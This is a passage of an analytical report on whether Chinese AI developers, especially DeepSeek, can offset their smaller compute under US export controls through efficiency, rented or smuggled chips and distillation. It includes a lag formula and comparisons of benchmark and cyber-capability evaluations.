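There is better evidence of smuggling in general. According to PhoneArena, the US Justice Department had recently broken up an operation that moved more than $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. In November 2026 the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a data-centre company operating in Malaysia, and six affiliates on suspicion of diverting AI chips to China. People familiar with the case told the Wall Street Journal that Megaspeed had arranged for billions of dollars' worth of top Nvidia chips to go to China. Nvidia said in 2025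 that its inquiry had found no reason to believe its products had been diverted.

McGuire, the former US official cited above on Huawei's output, says the listing will have almost no effect on Megaspeed's purchases because it lacks a designation that would extend it to foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware disagrees about the most advanced chips, since a separate worldwide rule already covers them and the listing means Washington will normally refuse a licence. Neither the listing nor either account names DeepSeek as a buyer.

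### Did DeepSeek rent chips abroad?

Until the rule of November 2026, Chinese developers could legally train on restricted chips by renting them in countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia, and the Journal reports that many did. Its industry sources say smuggled chips have also gone into several large clusters inside China, but that these fall far short of what Chinese developers need for training.

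There is little evidence that DeepSeek rented chips. The official who made the H100 allegation in June 2025 also said that the company was seeking remote access to American chips in Southeast Asia. After V4's release, two people in the semiconductor industry said that DeepSeek had still relied on Nvidia chips for training. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei* reports that it was unclear how DeepSeek got access to them and that remote use was still open to Chinese companies. DeepSeek did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. If DeepSeek did train V4 in a rented data centre, it may have broken no US rule. Whether it smuggled or rented the chips therefore matters for judging the company, but much less for judging how much compute it had.

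The new rule has already led bankers to reconsider plans to finance Nvidia chips for Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that was to provide computing power to ByteDance. It has also led Chinese companies to look at data centres in the United States and Europe, which they would access through local entities without obvious ties to China. Industry insiders told the Journal that such arrangements are risky and that large enough clusters will be hard to find. China's commerce ministry called the rule an abuse of export controls.

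### Did DeepSeek learn from other companies' models?

A developer can also save effort through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek openly distills its own models, as with V4's specialists. American companies accuse it of distilling their models too, against their terms of use.

In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, but did not publish that evidence. DeepSeek's researchers later told the referees of the R1 paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that V3's pre-training data consisted only of ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly, but DeepSeek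 says it did not include such text on purpose. The company says it took R1's roughly 600,000 reasoning examples from an earlier version of R1 and kept only the correct ones.

Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that the rebuttal was as convincing as any publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, could not be completely sure, but said that other labs' attempts to replicate R1 suggested DeepSeek's method worked well enough without OpenAI's examples. DeepSeek's denials cover V3's pre-training and R1's reasoning examples, but not the other instruction data that R1 partly reused from V3, such as examples of writing and translation.

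Anthropic made a more specific accusation in February 2026. It said it had traced more than 150,000 exchanges between fraudulent accounts and its Claude models to DeepSeek, and that many of them aimed to extract Claude's reasoning. It did not publish the exchanges, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond to reporters. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and has campaigned for export controls, but it is the only party with the account records.

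That number of exchanges is tiny next to V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens, but large next to a post-training dataset such as the roughly 805,000 examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. Copied answers could therefore have made DeepSeek's models better at reasoning or coding, but they could hardly have reduced the compute used for pre-training, which accounts for 96% of V3's reported GPU hours.

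## Can efficiency make up for having less compute?

DeepSeek's V3 needed a tenth of the operations per token that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did, and the Shenzhen engineers nearly tripled the speed at which the same Ascend chips trained V4-Pro. Gains of that size could make up for a lot of missing hardware if companies with more hardware didn't get them too, but they usually do.

### The shared-efficiency argument

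The case against relying on efficiency runs as follows:

1. A developer's progress depends on its effective compute, which is its hardware multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency.
2. Efficient methods spread. Companies publish them, researchers change employers, and rivals study released models.
3. A method that halves the computation needed for a given result does so for any company that adopts it, whatever the size of its cluster.
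4. Better methods therefore multiply everyone's effective compute by the same factor, and the ratio between two companies stays equal to the ratio of their hardware.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) states that a tenfold compute gap stays tenfold if both sides benefit equally from greater efficiency. Efficiency closes the gap only if the company with less hardware gains more from it.

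By most measures, the American lead in hardware is about tenfold. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. McGuire says American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. According to the Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, the large Horinger data centre, which houses many of Huawei's new chips, has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest American one. The gap in chip output is wider. Huawei will make only about a 25th as much computing power as Nvidia this year, but Chinese companies also use foreign chips.

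### What a tenfold gap means in months

Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of r each year, and the follower's grows at the same rate. The leader has G times as much hardware. The follower gets k times as much out of each chip, thanks to methods that the leader lacks. The follower then has k/G of the leader's effective compute, which is what the leader had some time ago:

lag in years = ln(G/k) ÷ ln(r)

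Here ln is the natural logarithm. A plausible value for r is 15, which combines a fivefold yearly gain from hardware with a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. If G is 10 and k is 1, the lag is 0.85 years, or about ten months. If the follower is twice as efficient, the lag falls to about seven months.

| Hardware gap (G) | Equal efficiency (k = 1) | Follower twice as efficient (k = 2) | Follower five times as efficient (k = 5) |
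|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 months | 7 months | 3 months |
| 25 | 14 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| 100 | 20 months | 17 months | 13 months |

The ten-month lag changes little with the growth rate. McGuire puts hardware growth for the largest training runs at 4.2-fold a year since 2018, which would lengthen the lag to eleven months.

The lag grows with the logarithm of the hardware gap, so widening the gap from tenfold to a hundredfold adds only ten months. Export controls could therefore work very well and still leave Chinese companies' best models less than two years behind. However, the number of copies of a model that a country can run falls in direct proportion to its hardware.

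### Which assumptions are weakest?

The value of k is the least certain because outsiders cannot measure a company's private methods, and it could well be below 1. Leading American developers publish much less than DeepSeek, so methods probably spread out of China more easily than into it. If the follower were half as efficient as the leader, a tenfold hardware gap would mean a lag of 13 months.

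The formula also assumes that equal effective compute produces equally good models, which is often wrong for individual models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. xAI's Grok 4 scores 147.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, released five months later, scores 146.5, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 120 times as many operations to train as DeepSeek-V3.2. Five months of normal progress in algorithms would account for a factor of less than two. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size.

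Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5, used an estimated one-eleventh of the compute, and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0. If the two firms were equally efficient, the formula would predict a lag of nearly 11 months. Moonshot seems to have done better, although the scores have margins of error of several points and the estimate of GPT-5's compute is speculative.

Epoch AI thinks the hardware gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years and may well grow, because American companies are building data centres with millions of chips. A leading company can also run more copies of its best model to speed up its own research, which would widen the performance gap even if the hardware ratio stayed the same.

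### Does scarcity produce better methods?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang says that the best researchers, because they are short of compute, "come up with extremely smart algorithms" (quoted in Gordon, 2026, *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*). This is plausible because a company whose training runs are many times larger loses many times more when an unproven design fails, so it has a reason to keep to designs it knows.

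But testing whether a new method works at scale takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI says that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments and that some methods help more as training runs get larger. The Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, is an example. Google and OpenAI, both rich in compute, developed the Transformer, the scaling laws and the first reasoning models. They can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

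DeepSeek's record only partly supports Huang. It is good evidence that a company short of chips can innovate, but much weaker evidence that the shortage caused the innovation, since most of V3's methods would also have helped a company with unlimited H100s.

### How cheaply can followers copy?

Copying is a stronger reason to expect a short lag, because a follower doesn't have to repeat the leader's failed experiments. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team came fairly close to its accuracy with perhaps half as much compute, though little public information was available. Several companies also followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months. Epoch AI puts the training of DeepSeek's R1 at about a tenth of o1's, but calls the o1 figure a guess.

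Chinese companies also build on each other's models. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs* cites people in the Chinese industry who say that DeepSeek releases a base model close to the frontier and other companies close the rest of the gap with their own post-training. If this is right, comparing one Chinese company's hardware with one American company's overstates the Chinese company's disadvantage, since several companies benefit from each of DeepSeek's pre-training runs.

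Training on a stronger model's answers probably saves the most compute. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it makes compute several times more effective. It can also take little data: DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 4 billion tokens of R1's output, and the 32-billion-parameter one scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics contest, compared with R1's 79.8%. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude, which would be about 100 billion tokens if each exchange averaged 10,000. At that length, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic traced to DeepSeek would total 1.5 billion tokens.

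Distillation works less well as the student model shrinks. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1 scored only 28.9% on AIME. Distilled models may also do well on the benchmarks their developers targeted and worse elsewhere, and a leader can keep its strongest model private. Above all, copying cannot put a follower ahead. A company that learns of a new method on the day of its release still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader keeps improving in that time.

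American companies can copy too, since they read Chinese papers and can download Chinese models. Epoch AI concludes that companies with a tenth of the compute probably cannot make up the whole difference, though it doesn't rule this out. If copying and distillation together made Chinese companies five times as efficient, the formula would give a lag of about three months.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

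Several organisations have measured the lag by how long ago a leading American or closed model performed as well as a newer rival does now. DeepSeek estimated its own lag in *DeepSeek-V4*, and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the same model in CAISI (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI lists its latest comparisons in *Open-weight models*. Open-weight models are those whose parameters anyone can download, and Chinese companies make most of the strongest ones.

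| Source | Models and tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | V4-Pro, reasoning | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | V4-Pro, five fields | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023, ECI | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, January to May 2026, ECI | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Open-weight models, cyberattack tasks, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, cyberattack tasks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

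Most of these lags are shorter than the ten months the formula gives for a tenfold gap and equal efficiency. The formula would give lags of four to eight months if Chinese companies were 1.6 to four times as efficient, which is about the gain Epoch AI expects from distillation. This is only a rough check, because a different hardware gap or growth rate would change the answer.

#### Why CAISI and DeepSeek disagree

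On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, V4-Pro is about as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to CAISI. Those models were about two months old. On its own tests, which it chose in advance, CAISI found V4-Pro about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

CAISI estimated ability with a method from school testing. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. On the resulting scale, V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the newest American model in the test, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were roughly 13 times V4-Pro's.

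The gap varies a lot between tests:

| Test | V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (contest mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (translating programs between languages) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
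| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4-Pro nearly keeps up on contest mathematics and science questions but falls far behind on ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, whose tasks are not public. Developers can train on public questions, on purpose or by accident, so the hidden tests are probably the better guide. CAISI belongs to the department that writes the export controls, so there is reason for some caution, although it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA result to check that it was running the model properly. CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models also found them behind the best American ones.

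#### The gap in cyberattack skills

AISI found that the lag had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro both did worse on longer tasks. In "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 only got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been the strongest model at cyberattacks. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks. It also warned that open-weight models might not soon match the closed models Mythos Preview, from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, which had made unusually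 large jumps in April.

Moonshot's K3 was an early test of whether efficiency can make up for having less compute. On its release in July, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) said China appeared to be rapidly erasing America's lead. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the cyber test "The Last Ones", compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks on flaws in the Chrome browser's code, the leading models took full control in 20 tasks on average and K3 in none. The results are preliminary, and K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone.

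The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. If so, it would make sense for the gap to be widest in hacking. American developers block many hacking requests in their public models, so a rival that trains on those models' answers would learn little about hacking from them. The two institutes tested the American models with those blocks switched off.

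### What the tests leave out

A lag of a few months can hide a large difference in ability. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of hard benchmarks, a score GPT-5.4 had reached only 3.4 months earlier. But by then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was at 60. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader was at the follower's level, from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. After a sudden jump like the one in April, the backward-looking gap can still be short when the forward-looking gap is long.

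Public benchmarks may also make the gap look too small. *How far behind are open models* finds that they understate it by almost a factor of two compared with private tests. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, some of which may run them badly.

All these comparisons measure the lag from the closed model's release date. Companies often finish a model well before they release it, so the true lag in know-how is probably somewhat longer.

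### Is a few months' lag good enough?

For many buyers, efficiency can make up for having less compute. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, but that K3 and GLM-5.3 can handle many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Gordon reports that DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4-Pro, compared with $30 at OpenAI and $25 at Anthropic.

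That comparison favors DeepSeek because the American prices are for stronger models. CAISI identified GPT-5.4 mini, which OpenAI had released five weeks before V4-Pro, as an American model of similar ability and price. V4-Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini. Prices can differ from costs, but these results look much more like similar efficiency at the two companies than a Chinese breakthrough that Americans had missed.

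Having a tenth of the leader's compute would also matter less if each tenfold increase improved models less than the one before, even if the follower stayed the same number of months behind. The results above show little sign of this. Scores on contest mathematics are bunching near 100%, but mostly because the questions are no longer hard enough, and the gaps on harder tests remain wide.

A short lag matters most where being first is valuable. AISI describes the cyber gap as the time defenders have to prepare before attackers can download models with similar abilities and no safeguards.

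### Training one model is the small part

Efficiency has helped most visibly in individual training runs, each of which uses little of a company's compute. At V3's speed, 50,000 H800s, about as many chips as SemiAnalysis believed DeepSeek had, could have pre-trained V4-Pro in about six days.

Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can copy from others. A company with fewer chips can still train a good model, but it can test fewer ideas along the way and has to wait longer for each result.

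The compute needed to serve users grows in proportion to their number, and the shortage is most visible here. In November 2026 DeepSeek set daily quotas for free users and limited each input to about 40,000 characters, citing "insufficient computing power", according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026). Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions soon after it released K3 in July, and apologised in October for limiting use after an update, according to Hindustan Times. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that research, and especially the release of new models, had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly for lack of compute.

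Part of the shortage comes from DeepSeek's popularity. World Journal's *DeepSeek因算力不足限縮使用* (2026) reports that customers of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, used 33.6 trillion tokens of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in one week of October, up from 7.2 trillion a week less than three months earlier. American companies have also rationed access. Gordon notes that OpenAI and Anthropic raised prices and limited use because of high demand, so limits on users alone don't show that export controls are the cause. The engineers' accounts and DeepSeek's decision to move chips from its chatbot to training are better evidence, since they show users and research competing for the same hardware.

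### Have the controls worked, or spurred China on?

Supporters of the controls can accept that Chinese engineers are excellent. McGuire argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, and that computing power is the only real American advantage. He says DeepSeek has repeatedly called compute its biggest constraint, most recently in its December 2025 paper on V3.2. He estimates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029.

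On this view, a short lag is a reason to keep the controls, because the better China's engineers are, the closer extra chips would bring them to the lead. If Chinese companies are twice as efficient as American ones, the formula gives a seven-month lag with a tenfold hardware gap, but less than two months with a threefold gap.

Critics reply that the controls gained only a few months and lost Nvidia its Chinese business. They also say the controls taught Chinese companies to do more with less computing power and pushed China to build its own chip industry. Gordon makes both points, and quotes Huang as saying it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek's models came out first on Huawei's chips. Once developers write their software for Huawei's Ascend chips, American companies could lose the Chinese market for good, and perhaps other markets where Chinese models are popular.

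The claim that export controls pushed Chinese firms to develop more efficient methods is hard to test, because nobody can observe what those firms would have done without the controls. DeepSeek published most of its best ideas, so if the controls did inspire them, American companies benefited too.

The claim about domestic chips is better supported, but the controls may not be the main cause of China's push to develop them. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, says Beijing has already decided that it cannot depend on other countries' technology. Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports support his view. Rui Ma of the research firm Tech Buzz China told the Journal that tighter controls could speed up China's efforts by making its technology companies take chip development more seriously, but that "it is going to take a while".

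DeepSeek's next model, V5, may provide better evidence. The Journal's sources say the company has been training it on Ascend chips, which earlier reports described only as a plan. If DeepSeek completes most of the training on them, the critics will have a much stronger case that the controls created a working alternative to Nvidia. But it would be unclear how many other companies could do the same, since Huawei's chips would still be scarce.
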